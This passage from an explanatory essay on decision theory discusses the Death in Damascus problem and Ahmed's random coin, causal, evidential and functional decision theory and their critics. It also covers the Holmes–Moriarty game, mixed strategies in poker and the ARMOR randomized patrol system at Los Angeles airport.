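| No | No | 5 | 5 − c |
| Yes | No | 5 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 0 if she stays undecided | 5 − c |
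| Yes | Yes | 0 if she stays undecided | 0 |

When Death can't foresee how indecision ends, the causal chooser does better. She has an even chance of surviving for free, whereas the evidential chooser either pays the merchant for that chance or, if Death can foresee the merchant's coin, goes to a city and dies there. Schwarz counts both cases as counterexamples to evidential decision theory. But the comparison lets only the causal chooser use her indecision to randomize. If the evidential chooser could also decide to leave the matter to her own indecision, her formula would give that option a value of 5, and she would take it. So the two cases count against evidential decision theory only if unpredictable indecision happens to a person without her being able to choose it.

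In Ahmed's own case, Death can foresee how the chooser's indecision will end but not how the merchant's coin will land. The evidential chooser gets 5 − c, and the undecided causal chooser dies. Schwarz replies that causal decision theory does not tell her to stay undecided. Skyrms's averaging rule assigns a value of 5 to being evenly undecided between the cities. Schwarz thinks this is wrong when Death knows how the indecision will end, because the chooser is then sure to die and her state of mind is worth 0. Either city is still worth 5 with Death's location held fixed, so she would rather do almost anything than remain undecided.

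No other state of mind is stable either. Let x, y and z be her probabilities of going to Aleppo, staying in Damascus and buying the coin. Death will certainly find her unless she buys, so her present state is worth z(5 − c). If he is equally likely to wait in either city for someone who buys the coin, then

U(go) = 10y + 5z

U(stay) = 10x + 5z

At least one of these is always greater than z(5 − c), so there is always a city that looks better than her present state of mind. This is true even when she is certain to buy the coin, since both cities are then worth 5. With no fee, buying the coin would also be worth 5 and the plan would be stable, but any fee, however small, leaves her with no stable option.

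Schwarz's defence is that causal decision theory doesn't recommend that the traveller refuse the coin and die, because it doesn't recommend any of her options. He admits this is "a little awkward". He also allows that some unstable states are better than others, as measured by their own expected value. Buying the coin is best by this measure, since z(5 − c) is greatest when z is 1. This concedes most of what Ahmed wants, because a traveller who has to act, and who uses Schwarz's measure to choose among unstable options, will pay the merchant.

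Schwarz still doubts that she would be rational to do so. Suppose the fee is the loss of both her arms. If that is less bad for her than an even chance of death, evidential decision theory tells her to pay it. But once she is confident that she will toss the coin, she should expect an even chance of surviving if she goes straight to Aleppo with her arms intact. Schwarz suspects that the coin appeals to us because we assume that some option must be rational and see that going to either city isn't. If no option is rational, ruling out both cities doesn't make the coin rational. The example makes the coin less attractive, but it doesn't give her a better plan because, as Schwarz notes, Death would have foreseen a decision to go straight to Aleppo.

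Schwarz returned to the problem in *Decision problems without equilibria*, where he supposes that Death always foresees how indecision ends but is right only 60 per cent of the time about people who make a straight choice. A straight choice gives the traveller a 40 per cent chance of surviving, and indecision gives her none. It seems clear that she should pick a city, although neither choice is ratifiable. Schwarz lists several possible responses to such cases but does not commit himself to any. Perhaps every option is irrational, decision theory gives no answer, it is indeterminate what she may do, or we need a further rule for choosing among unstable options.

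In a comment on the post, a reader named Dmitri objects that a theorem guarantees an equilibrium however we list the options. If we add "be undecided" as an option that always ends in death, the equilibrium gives it a probability of zero and splits the probability evenly between the cities. But someone evenly divided between the cities is undecided, so the theory would both require and forbid indecision. Dmitri concludes that indecision should not count as an option. Schwarz agrees, but replies that indecision can still be the solution to a decision problem, and that any theory that allows this has to take the harm of being undecided into account.

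The same post contains a case that makes it hard to insist that a rational choice be stable. The god Dionysos has probably predicted which of three cities the traveller will choose. If he predicted Aleppo or Damascus, she will have an unpleasant evening in the predicted city, worth −1, which she can avoid by going to the other of the two. In Homs, another god will torture her, which is worth −10. If Dionysos predicted Homs, he will also poison the other two cities, which makes Homs worth −20 and either of the others −25. Homs is ratifiable, because someone who has settled on it expects Dionysos to have predicted it and the other cities to be worse. Aleppo and Damascus are not ratifiable, although anyone who chose one of them would probably lose only 1. Schwarz is unsure whether the traveller should go to Homs. If she may reasonably choose an unstable option to avoid torture, it is hard to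 see why she may not also choose one for an even chance of living.

### What could explain Death's power

Lu, in an undergraduate dissertation at the London School of Economics, also points out that the traveller may have a free way to randomise. If she can't do it in her head, she can toss the penny she was going to give the merchant. Ahmed's case therefore requires that she has no free source of randomness that Death can't predict. With a free coin, the two theories hardly disagree, since causal decision theory allows her to toss it if she thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city.

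Lu's main question is how Death could foresee the outcome of the traveller's indecision when he can't foresee the coin toss. Even at the end of her deliberation, the traveller does not know which city she will go to. A decision problem has to be one that a person could coherently believe she faces, so the traveller needs some idea of how Death predicts her choice.

Lu considers two explanations of how Death could predict the agent's choice. Death might fit statistical models to her past behaviour. But even if she has gone to Aleppo every Monday of her life, meeting Death on Sunday changes what she is likely to do. He also has no records of how she behaved on similar occasions, because if she had met him before, she would probably be dead, and if she had survived many such meetings, she would have no reason to think he was good at predicting her. Death might instead simulate her reasoning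 with all her beliefs and desires, but the simulation would become undecided at the same point as she did and stop there. Lu concludes that neither explanation works, and suspects that Ahmed has not described a genuine decision problem.

These arguments are weaker than they look. Death could learn from how other people break ties, and many may do so predictably, for example by taking the first option that comes to mind. Death could also simulate what her brain does when her reasons don't settle the choice, even if it looks like chance to her. Soares and Levinstein make this assumption about the traveller's mental coin, since otherwise Death could not be a perfect or nearly perfect forecaster. On the evidential view, a cheap coin is worth buying for anyone who faces a forecaster slightly better than chance, so we need only explain how Death could have that slight advantage.

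Lu thinks that the traveller should refuse the coin even if Death's powers make sense, and uses two penalty kicks to explain why we might think otherwise. In both, the goalkeeper saves 99 per cent of penalties, and the kicker has a gadget that can randomise the direction of the kick but leaves a small scar. The first goalkeeper decides where to dive by watching the kicker's muscles and face. The kicker should press the button at the moment of the kick, and causal decision theory recommends this too, because the goalkeeper has not yet made his prediction and the gadget will make it less reliable. The second goalkeeper makes his prediction when the kicker steps onto the pitch, then closes his eyes. Lu thinks that using the gadget here is pointless, since the goalkeeper's choice is already fixed, and that people who want to buy Ahmed's coin are imagining the first goalkeeper.

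This helps to separate the cases, but it will not persuade someone who disagrees about Damascus. The goalkeeper with closed eyes still saves 99 per cent of ordinary penalties but can save only about half of those the gadget directs. Anyone impressed by the difference in survival rates in Damascus will want to press the button here too.

How much a causal decision theorist should pay for the coin toss depends on when the merchant offers it. Suppose he comes before Death has made his prediction and asks the traveller to commit herself to the toss. If she refuses, she can expect to choose a city herself and survive with probability 1 − a. If she agrees, her commitment causes Death to lose his advantage. A causal decision theorist should then pay anything below 10a − 5, the same limit as for an evidential decision theorist. Once Death has written his prediction in his book, she should pay nothing.

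Lu concedes that causal decision theorists will fare badly if the case is genuine and they have no other way of randomising, but blames the odd situation and Ahmed's restriction on mixed strategies. Lu compares the case to a demon who punishes people for deliberating as causal decision theorists do. But Death treats all travellers who would do the same thing alike, whatever their reasons, and any of them could have bought the coin. *Functional Decision Theory* draws this distinction in defence of Newcomb's problem, where the forecaster also responds to what people choose, not how they choose it. A causal decision theorist can still say that the free cities looked better when Death's location was held fixed, but that is a defence of her way of evaluating options, and the comparison with the demon adds nothing to it.

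### Functional decision theory and the random coin

Someone can think that the traveller should buy the coin without accepting evidential decision theory. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, combines evidential and causal decision theory to deal with some of Ahmed's other counterexamples, though he doesn't claim to have solved them all. Soares and Levinstein use Ahmed's case to argue for functional decision theory, which holds that you should choose as if you were setting the output of your decision procedure, both in yourself and in anyone who runs or models it.

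Its formula is easiest to understand beside the causal one. Write P(s | do(x)) for the probability of s if we reached in and made x true, changing whatever depends on x and nothing else. Causal decision theory evaluates an option by

Σ P(s | do(the act is a)) u(a, s)

and functional decision theory by

Σ P(s | do(the procedure's output is a)) u(a, s).

If we change only the traveller's act, Death stays where he is, but if we change the output of her procedure, we also change the output of Death's copy and therefore the city where he waits. *Functional Decision Theory* compares this to two working calculators on opposite sides of the world. Both will give 7,336 as the sum of 6,288 and 1,048, although neither causes the other's answer. Yudkowsky and Soares call this kind of connection *subjunctive dependence*. The connection weakens but doesn't disappear if Death's model is imperfect.

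Soares and Levinstein call their version of Ahmed's problem Random Coin. The traveller's life is worth $1,000, choosing either city is free, and the coin costs $1. Death predicts perfectly whether she will buy the coin and where she will go if she doesn't, but he predicts the toss no better than chance.

| | Causal value | Functional value |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 1,000 × P(Death in Aleppo) | 0 |
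| Flee to Aleppo | 1,000 × P(Death in Damascus) | 0 |
| Buy the coin | 499 | 499 |

In the causal column, one of the cities is always worth at least 500, so the coin is worth at least a dollar less than that city. In the functional column, the traveller supposes that her procedure outputs "stay". Death's copy of the procedure then also outputs "stay", so she dies. The same happens with "flee". If the procedure outputs "buy", Death knows only that she will toss a coin, so she has an even chance of surviving. Soares and Levinstein find it hard to believe that even committed causal decision theorists would refuse to buy the coin.

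Evidential decision theory gives the same figures as the functional column, but for a different reason. Soares and Levinstein separate the two theories with a case they call XOR Blackmail. A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate forecaster, who knows whether the rumour is true, sends her a letter asking for $1,000. He sends it only if either the house is sound and she will pay, or it has termites and she will refuse. Given that she has the letter, paying would mean that the house is sound, so an evidential decision theorist pays. A functional decision theorist refuses, because the output of her decision procedure can affect whether the letter arrives but not whether the house has termites. In Random Coin, however, the output does affect where Death goes, because he has copied the procedure.

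### Death on Olympus

Soares and Levinstein admit that some other version of causal decision theory might recommend the coin, so they add a case in which, they think, every standard version fails. The traveller can stay in Damascus, go to Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. Death has predicted which she will do. If she escapes him, she will live for ever, which she values at $1,000. If she dies on Olympus, she will speak with the gods, which she values at $1,501. After the cost of the climb, dying there is worth $500 to her and surviving there is worth −$1.

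| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Each city *dominates* Olympus, meaning that it is better in every column. So causal decision theory must reject the climb whatever the traveller believes about Death. Whichever city she chooses instead, Death will be there and she will get nothing. Soares and Levinstein know of only one version of the theory that does not reject the climb, a nonstandard one by Wolfgang Spohn, which also recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

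The functional decision theorist climbs Olympus. Dominance compares the options within each column, assuming that Death's location would be the same whichever she chose. She rejects this assumption because Death uses her decision procedure to decide where to go. If it outputs "Olympus", he will be on Olympus. If Death predicts perfectly, only three of the nine outcomes can occur, and they are worth 0 in either city and 500 on Olympus. She could get the 1,000 that makes the cities look better in the last column only if Death had predicted her wrongly.

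Climbing Olympus can be the better choice even if Death sometimes predicts wrongly. If he is right with probability a about each of the three destinations, a city is worth 1,000(1 − a) on average and Olympus is worth 500a − (1 − a), so Olympus is worth more when a exceeds about two thirds. Evidential decision theory also recommends the climb, but Soares and Levinstein think that only functional decision theory recommends it for the right reason.

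Soares and Levinstein present this as a more general counterexample than Random Coin, but it is less likely to change anyone's mind. Causal decision theorists already accept a dominance argument in Newcomb's problem, where they take both boxes and usually end up poorer. They can make the same argument here. If Death has gone to Olympus, the traveller could live for ever by staying at home, so it would be a mistake to climb up and die for a conversation. Soares and Levinstein say that Newcomb's problem can't settle the dispute because intuitions about it are so divided. Random Coin is harder for causal decision theorists, since neither city dominates the coin, and refusing to use it looks wrong even to many people who take both boxes.

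Death on Olympus doesn't involve chance either, since its best plan is a pure option that Death foresees completely. On the functional view, randomness is valuable in Random Coin only because it keeps Death from learning something that would get the agent killed.

### Criticism of functional decision theory

*Cheating Death in Damascus* appeared in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 2020, but *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* notes that functional decision theory has had more support from the online rationality community than from academic decision theorists. Schwarz refereed *Functional Decision Theory* for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions, and the editors then rejected it. He published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*.

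Yudkowsky and Soares claim that people who follow functional decision theory do better. They argue that people should act as they would have committed themselves to act in advance. A causal decision theorist would agree to use the coin before Death made his prediction but refuses it afterwards, and they think a good theory shouldn't require her to commit herself in advance. They report that some causal decision theorists, including Joyce, accept this inconsistency over time as rational. Schwarz replies that whether followers of the theory do better depends on what we count. People known never to pay blackmailers may receive fewer demands. But someone who has already received a demand for a dollar, and would be ruined by refusing, does better by paying, and Schwarz calls it "insane" to refuse.

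Another of his examples counts against functional decision theory even when the theory is judged by how a whole life goes. A man is sure that having children would make him miserable. He also has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory's output were "don't have children", he might never have been born, and he would rather exist unhappily than not at all. So if he follows the theory, he has children, and his life is much worse than a causal decision theorist's would be in his place.

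Defenders of functional decision theory often dismiss such cases as unfair. In one example, a government tortures everyone who believes in the theory. A LessWrong commenter replied that one could invent a world that punishes the followers of any theory, and claimed that functional decision theory wins in fair problems. That is a good answer to the torture case, but it does not obviously work for the unhappy father, because nobody in his story punishes a theory. The man gets into trouble because he treats his own decision as if it settled his father's, just as the traveller treats hers as if it settled Death's prediction.

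Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, objects more generally to such comparisons. He argues that for almost any two decision theories, each does better on average than the other in some cases. He describes a case with several successive choices in which evidential decision theory predictably does worse than causal decision theory. By this standard, Ahmed cannot refute causal decision theory just by showing that buyers of his coin survive more often. He also needs the judgement that they were right to buy it.

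A deeper problem is that it is unclear what it means to suppose that a fixed procedure gave a different output. If the traveller's procedure outputs "buy", that is a mathematical fact, like the fact that 6,288 plus 1,048 is 7,336. To work out the value of staying, she has to ask what would have happened if the procedure had output "stay", which is like asking what would have happened if the sum had come out differently. Philosophers call such questions *counterpossible*. The functional formula relies on them, and nobody has a satisfactory general account of how to answer them.

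Schwarz explains why this matters. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a false assumption, which is how proofs by contradiction work. If the traveller reasoned in the same way, she could conclude that if her procedure had output "stay", Death would have been in Damascus, and also that he would have been in Aleppo. Her probabilities would also become incoherent, since she would be certain of basic arithmetic while accepting something that contradicts it. Finally, a procedure handles many problems, and the theory doesn't specify how much else would change if it had output "stay" in Random Coin. If its answer in Newcomb's problem would change too, she might end up choosing an option here because of what it would mean for that problem.

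Yudkowsky and Soares say the main drawback of their theory compared with causal decision theory is that it lacks an account of counterpossibles, but they consider the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though it may be impossible for it to be false. The traveller also only needs to work out how a prediction of her would change, which people seem to manage in everyday life. The comparison with conjectures is fair while she does not yet know what her procedure will output. It is less helpful once she has worked that out and wants to justify her answer, because she then knows that the alternative is impossible.

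Some defenders argue that causal decision theory has the same problem, since it requires working out what would happen if a person did something that the past had made impossible. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* answers that causal decision theory holds fixed only how things causally depend on the act, not the initial conditions of the universe. It therefore never has to suppose both that the past guarantees one act and that the person does another.

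Soares and Levinstein acknowledge a related gap if Death uses only an approximation of the traveller's procedure. They have no general account of when two procedures are similar enough for their outputs to change together. In Random Coin they avoid this problem by stipulating that Death has a copy or near copy of her procedure. If the forecaster has merely watched her for years, the theory gives no definite answer until someone specifies how much of his prediction would change with her output.

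Schwarz suggests a simpler approach that would avoid the impossible supposition. The traveller could ask what would happen if she were the kind of person who buys the coin. Such people exist, so the question supposes nothing mathematically impossible, and it leads to the same decision in Random Coin. If she were the kind who buys, Death would have predicted the purchase but would not have known where to wait. If she were the kind who stays, he would be in Damascus.

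## Opponents who know the plan but not the draw

No known forecaster predicts as well as Death, but an ordinary opponent who is clever enough, or has watched someone for long enough, may also work out how that person is likely to choose. Game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, has considered such opponents from the beginning.

### Holmes and Moriarty

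*Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the book by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern that established game theory, takes one of its examples from Conan Doyle. Sherlock Holmes is on a train from London to Dover, where he can escape to the Continent. As the train pulls out, he sees Professor Moriarty on the platform and rightly assumes that Moriarty will hire a special train and overtake him. Holmes can stay on until Dover or get off at Canterbury, the only stop on the way. Moriarty is intelligent enough to realize this and has the same choice. If they get off at the same station, Moriarty will kill Holmes.

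Carter (1988), in *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes*, reproduces the payoffs that von Neumann and Morgenstern gave to Moriarty:

| | Holmes goes to Dover | Holmes gets off at Canterbury |
|---|---|---|
| Moriarty goes to Dover | 100 | 0 |
| Moriarty gets off at Canterbury | −50 | 100 |

The 0 means that Holmes survives but hasn't left England, and the −50 means that he escapes to the Continent. Holmes's payoffs are the same numbers with the signs reversed, so this is a *zero-sum game*, in which whatever one player gains the other loses. The choice of numbers is subjective, as Scientific American's *The Game Theory Hidden in the Mind of Sherlock Holmes* points out, but everything else is calculated from them.

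Suppose Holmes goes to Dover with probability h, and Moriarty discovers h but not the draw. Moriarty can then expect

Dover: 100h

Canterbury: −50h + 100(1 − h) = 100 − 150h

and he will choose whichever is larger. If Holmes is certain to go to Dover, Moriarty gets 100 by going there too. If Holmes is certain to get off at Canterbury, Moriarty again gets 100. As h rises from 0, Canterbury becomes less attractive to Moriarty and Dover more attractive, so Holmes does best where the two are equal. This happens when 100h = 100 − 150h, or h = 2/5, and Moriarty can then expect only 40 from either station. So a plan that Holmes can afford to let Moriarty discover has to be mixed.

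The same calculation works for Moriarty. If he goes to Dover with probability m, Holmes's expected loss is 150m − 50 if Holmes goes to Dover and 100 − 100m if he gets off at Canterbury. These are equal when m = 3/5, and Holmes's expected loss is then 40 either way.

If both men follow these plans, they meet at Dover with probability 3/5 × 2/5 = 0.24 and at Canterbury with probability 2/5 × 3/5 = 0.24. Moriarty therefore has a 48 per cent chance of catching Holmes. Holmes has a 16 per cent chance of escaping to the Continent and a 36 per cent chance of getting off at Canterbury while Moriarty travels on to Dover.

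Conan Doyle's story ends with that last outcome. Von Neumann and Morgenstern remark in a footnote that this complete victory is somewhat misleading, since the odds favour Moriarty and Holmes is "as good as 48% dead" when the train leaves Victoria. Carter objects that they have confused a probability with an outcome. Holmes will end up either alive or dead, and nothing in game theory counts against a story in which he lives. Carter is right about the story, which has the most likely of the four possible endings. But the footnote may be a joke, and it seems harsh to conclude from it that von Neumann and Morgenstern hadn't fully understood their own theory.

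Holmes also can't guarantee the figure of 48 per cent, because his chance of survival depends on what Moriarty does. If Holmes keeps to his plan and Moriarty goes to Canterbury, Moriarty will catch him 60 per cent of the time. But Holmes will reach the Continent the other 40 per cent of the time, which compensates for the greater risk and keeps Moriarty's average payoff at 40, as the plan guarantees.

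### When randomising helps one chooser

For a single chooser, some mixed plan is better than every pure option when the opponent can respond to the plan but not to the draw, provided each pure option is bad enough once the opponent has responded to it. If Death ignores the plan, the averaging argument applies, and if he can foresee the draw, randomizing doesn't help. When he can respond only to the plan, changing it changes where he is likely to be, so the value of a mixture is no longer an average of the values of its components.

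With k equally good cities and a Death who can visit only one of them, it is easy to work out how much protection a mixed plan can give. Let the traveller go to city i with probability p(i). The worst thing that Death can do, knowing these probabilities, is to go to the likeliest city. The traveller then survives with probability

1 − (the largest p(i)).

Since the k probabilities add up to 1, the largest is at least 1/k, and it equals 1/k only if they are all the same. The best survival chance she can guarantee is therefore 1 − 1/k, which she gets by choosing every city with equal probability. This guaranteed chance is 50 per cent for two cities and 90 per cent for ten, compared with zero if she chooses one city with certainty.

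Randomising can occasionally help even without an opponent. Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, describes a driver, invented by Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein, who has to turn just after the second of two identical barns to get home but can't remember whether she has already passed one. Getting home is worth 3, turning too early is worth 0, and never turning is worth 1. If she always turns at a barn, she gets 0, and if she never turns, she gets 1. Turning with probability 1/4 at each barn gets her home 3/16 of the time and is worth 9/8 on average. Because she can't tell the barns apart, she can only pass the first and turn at the second if she randomises. In Damascus the traveller makes only one choice, so randomising helps her only by hiding that choice from Death.

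### How the forecaster responds

A forecaster who knows the traveller's plan may use it in different ways. In the proof above, Death goes to the city she is more likely to choose. He might instead choose at random, independently of her draw but with the same probabilities, as he does in Bell and colleagues' version of the problem. The blog post *[Error]: Statistical Death in Damascus* introduces such a forecaster as Death's assistant.

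An uneven plan hurts the traveller less if Death matches her probabilities than if he always goes to the likelier city. If she stays with probability p, she and a matching Death end up in different cities with probability 2p(1 − p). For p = 0.6 this is 48 per cent, compared with 40 per cent if Death goes to the likelier city. If she is equally likely to choose either city, her chance is 50 per cent in both cases.

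The difference matters once the journey has a price, as in Soares and Levinstein's version, where the traveller's life is worth $1,000 and the ride costs $1. Against a Death who goes to the likelier city, she should stay with probability exactly one half, which is worth $499.50. Against one who matches her probabilities, a plan of staying with probability p is worth

W(p) = 2,000p(1 − p) − (1 − p),

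where the first term is the value of her chance of surviving and the second is the average fare. The slope of W is 2,001 − 4,000p, so the best plan has p = 2,001/4,000 = 0.50025. For a life worth L and a fare of c, it is 1/2 + c/(4L).

This isn't the balance point of 0.5005, which comes from holding Death's probabilities fixed while comparing the two cities. Here, his probabilities change along with the traveller's own while she looks for the best plan. (The post has "Error" in its title because its author, in working out what causal decision theory recommends, made the two probabilities equal before differentiating instead of afterwards.)

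With a fare of $1, the two plans differ in value by about a hundredth of a cent. With a fare of $200, the best plan is to stay with probability 0.55, which is worth $405, while the balance point of 0.6 is worth $400. But the better plan isn't ratifiable. A traveller who has settled on 0.55 thinks that Death is in Damascus with probability 0.55, so staying outright is worth $450 to her and leaving only $350. She would therefore rather drop the plan and stay. If Death foresees this, she will die in Damascus, so she can benefit from the better plan only if she can stick to it.

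Some forecasters punish randomising itself. In his original article on Newcomb's problem, Robert Nozick specified that the opaque box will be empty if the agent chooses at random. Without this rule, an agent could gain by randomising. Suppose the forecaster puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box whenever the agent is more likely than not to take only that box. An agent who takes only that box with probability 0.51 will always find the $1,000,000 there, and 49% of the time she will also collect the other $1,000. She averages $1,000,490, compared with $1,000,000 if she always takes one box.

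Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, finds Nozick's restriction unmotivated and compares it to leaving the box empty for anyone who uses logarithms while deliberating. The comparison is a little unfair, because tossing a coin makes people harder to predict and using logarithms doesn't. Still, a forecaster who punishes coin-tossing responds to how people choose as well as to what they choose, as Paul Weirich's vengeful version of Death does. Cases with such a forecaster don't show whether being unpredictable would otherwise have been useful.

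Newcomb's problem does not need the rule if the forecaster matches the agent's probabilities. In a version by Scott Aaronson that Neal mentions, the forecaster puts the million in the box with the same probability p that the agent takes one box. The agent then gets 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p) on average, which is greatest when p is 1, so she gains nothing by randomizing. Damascus is different because the traveller wants Death to be wrong about her, whichever city she goes to.

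A forecaster's record of success doesn't show which of these rules he uses. Neal imagines that half of all agents take one box with probability 0.8 and the rest with probability 0.2, and that the forecaster can tell the groups apart perfectly. He predicts each agent's likelier choice and is right 80 per cent of the time in both groups. But an agent who has settled on taking one box with probability 0.8 can work out that the forecaster predicted one box, so she knows that the million is there whatever she draws. Similarly, a traveller who had settled on staying in Damascus with probability 0.8 would know that Death was there, and would want to leave.

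Finally, a forecaster might simulate the chooser. Neal argues that nearly perfect prediction in Newcomb's problem would require simulating the agent's thoughts, which is beyond present technology and may be impossible. Neal also argues that an agent may do best by choosing at random if the forecaster runs several somewhat unreliable simulations.

A simple model for Damascus shows how simulation is related to the other methods. Suppose that every simulated traveller follows the real traveller's plan but tosses her own coin, and Death goes wherever most of the simulated travellers go. With a single simulation, he matches the traveller's probabilities. With a very large number, he almost always goes to the likelier city. Three simulations give something in between:

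| Probability of staying | Survival if Death matches (one simulation) | Survival with three simulations | Survival if Death goes to the likelier city |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 48% | 47% | 40% |
| 0.9 | 18% | 12% | 10% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All of this depends on the coin landing independently in the simulations. Neal notes that a detailed simulation would have to include the agent's surroundings and might even reproduce the coin toss accurately, in which case Death would know the draw.

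Simulation could also change what causal decision theory recommends. On a functionalist view, which holds that having a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of, an accurately simulated agent would be conscious and unable to tell that she was simulated. Neal concludes that causal decision theory then recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem, because the agent may be the simulation, whose choice helps determine what goes into the box. A causal decision theorist in Damascus could similarly reason that her own choice might determine which city Death goes to. That would give her a reason, absent from the ordinary problem, to toss a coin.

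### Why follow a mixed plan?

If Moriarty goes to Dover with probability 3/5, Holmes loses 40 on average whether he goes to Dover, gets off at Canterbury or mixes the two in any proportion. It is therefore unclear why he should use the probabilities 2/5 and 3/5. Zollman points out that this problem is general, since standard decision theory permits a mixture only when all its components are equally good and never requires one.

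A decision theory could sometimes rank a mixture above its components, but Zollman thinks this would have a strange consequence. Someone who prefers tossing the coin to going to Aleppo will think her situation has got worse when the coin sends her to Aleppo. She would rather not look at the coin, and if she does look, she will want to toss it again. In the Death in Damascus problem, this depends on when Death can read her mind. If he can do so only before the toss, she has no reason to be unhappy with the result. If he can still do so afterwards, he can find out where she is going once she has seen the coin, so she will want to toss again.

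One answer to the puzzle is that the chooser often has to commit before the opponent moves, like a traveller who meets the merchant before Death has made his prediction. A mixed plan may then be strictly better than any pure one. Once the opponent has responded, the chooser may well be indifferent between the options, but this doesn't mean she was wrong to adopt the plan.

Poker players face a realistic version of this problem. A player who bluffs in a predictable pattern loses money to anyone who learns it, and over thousands of hands a good opponent can seem to know what she is thinking. She could change her habits, but her opponent may adapt faster. Zollman reports that the professional Annie Duke had this trouble with Erik Seidel, who knew her play well. She stopped trying to outguess him, switched to a strategy that limited how much he could exploit her, and won. One match doesn't prove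 that the strategy was why she won, but the example shows that an opponent can know someone's plan without supernatural powers. Randomising still doesn't help against an opponent who can read from a player's face whether she is bluffing.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's solution is also safe, since Holmes can't lose more than 40 on average however well Moriarty predicts him. Zollman doubts that safety alone gives a standard decision theorist a reason to mix, because such a theorist maximises expected utility and gives the worst case no special weight. If Holmes has good evidence that Moriarty is more than 60 per cent likely to go to Dover, he should get off at Canterbury. But he should mix if he suspects Moriarty will anticipate any such reasoning.

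Another answer is that the chooser needs to conceal her choice, whether or not she knows it herself. Zollman says that if Death couldn't foresee the traveller's choice, going to Aleppo for certain would be as good as tossing a coin. On this view, her own uncertainty is only a side effect of keeping Death uncertain.

Richard Bellman and David Blackwell showed in 1949 how a poker player can conceal her bluffs without tossing a coin. In Zollman's simplified version of their game, the responder's card is a number y between 0 and 1 that both players can see, and the bettor's card is a number drawn uniformly from the same range that only she can see. Each player puts $1 into the pot. The bettor may then bet $2 or check, and if she bets, the responder must match the bet or give up the pot. If the hands are compared, the higher card wins.

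The bettor should always bet with the better card. If y is at least 1/3, she should also bluff with probability (1 − y)/(2y) when she has a losing card, because a third of her bets are then bluffs and the responder gains nothing on average by calling. He wins $4 on a third of his calls and loses $2 on the rest. When y is 0.6, for example, she should bluff with a third of her losing cards. She could roll a die to decide, or she could bluff whenever her card is below 0.2 and check whenever it is between 0.2 and 0.6. Even if the responder knows this rule, he can't tell a bluff from a good hand, because he can't see her card.

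The economist John Harsanyi generalised the idea by supposing that each player's payoffs vary slightly with a private mood or preference that the other player can't observe. Each player can then choose a definite action based on this private fact, and in most games of interest the frequencies of these actions approach those of the mixed solution as the variations shrink towards zero. Many game theorists now think of a mixed strategy as a description of what the other players believe, not of anyone tossing coins. Zollman takes this as evidence that there is little reason to randomise as such.

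But a private card can hide a player's choice only if the opponent can't see the card. Death predicts reliably because he knows so much about the traveller, and he could probably use her moods and private tastes too. A coin or other chance device may then be her only way to hide her choice. The argument from concealment therefore explains why randomising helps, and why a poker player can often manage without it but someone facing Death cannot.

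### Random patrols at Los Angeles airport

Police who guard a large site have a similar problem, with an attacker in the position of the forecaster. He can watch the site for weeks and learn how often officers are in each place, but he may not know where they will be on the day he comes. According to the police at Los Angeles International Airport, they used to alternate checkpoints, so that one in use today would be closed tomorrow, and anyone who noticed this could predict where the next one would be. In August 2007, they began a trial of ARMOR, a program that chooses at random where to put vehicle checkpoints on the roads into the airport. From that November, they also used it to assign dog patrols to the terminals. *Deployed ARMOR Protection* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2008) describes the system.

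ARMOR treats the problem as a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader commits to a plan and a follower sees the plan before choosing. Pita and colleagues use a small example to show why a leader may benefit from this. In each cell, the leader's payoff comes first:

| | Follower chooses C | Follower chooses D |
|---|---|---|
| Leader chooses A | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader chooses B | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

If both choose at the same time, A is better for the leader whatever the follower does. The follower can see this and chooses C, so the leader gets 2. If the leader can commit to B, the follower switches to D and the leader gets 3. If the leader commits instead to an even mixture of A and B, the follower still prefers D and the leader averages 3.5. The follower prefers D as long as the probability of A is below 2/3, so the leader can average almost 3.67. The follower's knowledge of the plan helps the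 leader here, because without it the follower would choose C.

At the airport, the police are the leader and the attacker is the follower. Each possible set of checkpoints is one of the leader's actions, and the attacker either chooses a road or doesn't attack. The payoffs depend on how much damage an attack by that road would do and on how likely a checkpoint is to catch the attacker. Catching him is harder in heavy traffic. The game isn't zero-sum, since an attacker may gain publicity even if the police catch him. The police also don't know what kind of attacker they face, so the program uses several types with different abilities and aims, and assigns a probability to each. It then searches for the probabilities of choosing each set of checkpoints that give the police the highest average payoff when every type makes his best response.

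In the game for the dog patrols, the police had 784 possible actions. Each type of attacker had eight, since it could attack one of the seven terminals or not attack. The program solved the game with four types of attacker within 80 seconds. An older method could handle only two types within a 20-minute limit.

Suppose there are three roads and enough officers for two checkpoints, and the first two roads are much more important than the third. The program's solution might be to guard the first two roads together with probability 0.7, and each of the other two pairs with probability 0.15. For each time slot, the program then draws one pair with these probabilities and suggests it to the police. Over many days, each important road has a checkpoint 85 per cent of the time and the third road 30 per cent of the time. Never guarding the third road would protect the important roads better in the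 short run, but an attacker would soon learn to use the third.

Officers can require or forbid a checkpoint, for example because they have specific intelligence about a road. If they do this often, they change the probabilities and may make the schedule predictable again, so the program warns them when they force an unlikely combination or forbid a likely one. Pita and colleagues had a computer choose the combination partly because people are bad at producing random sequences.

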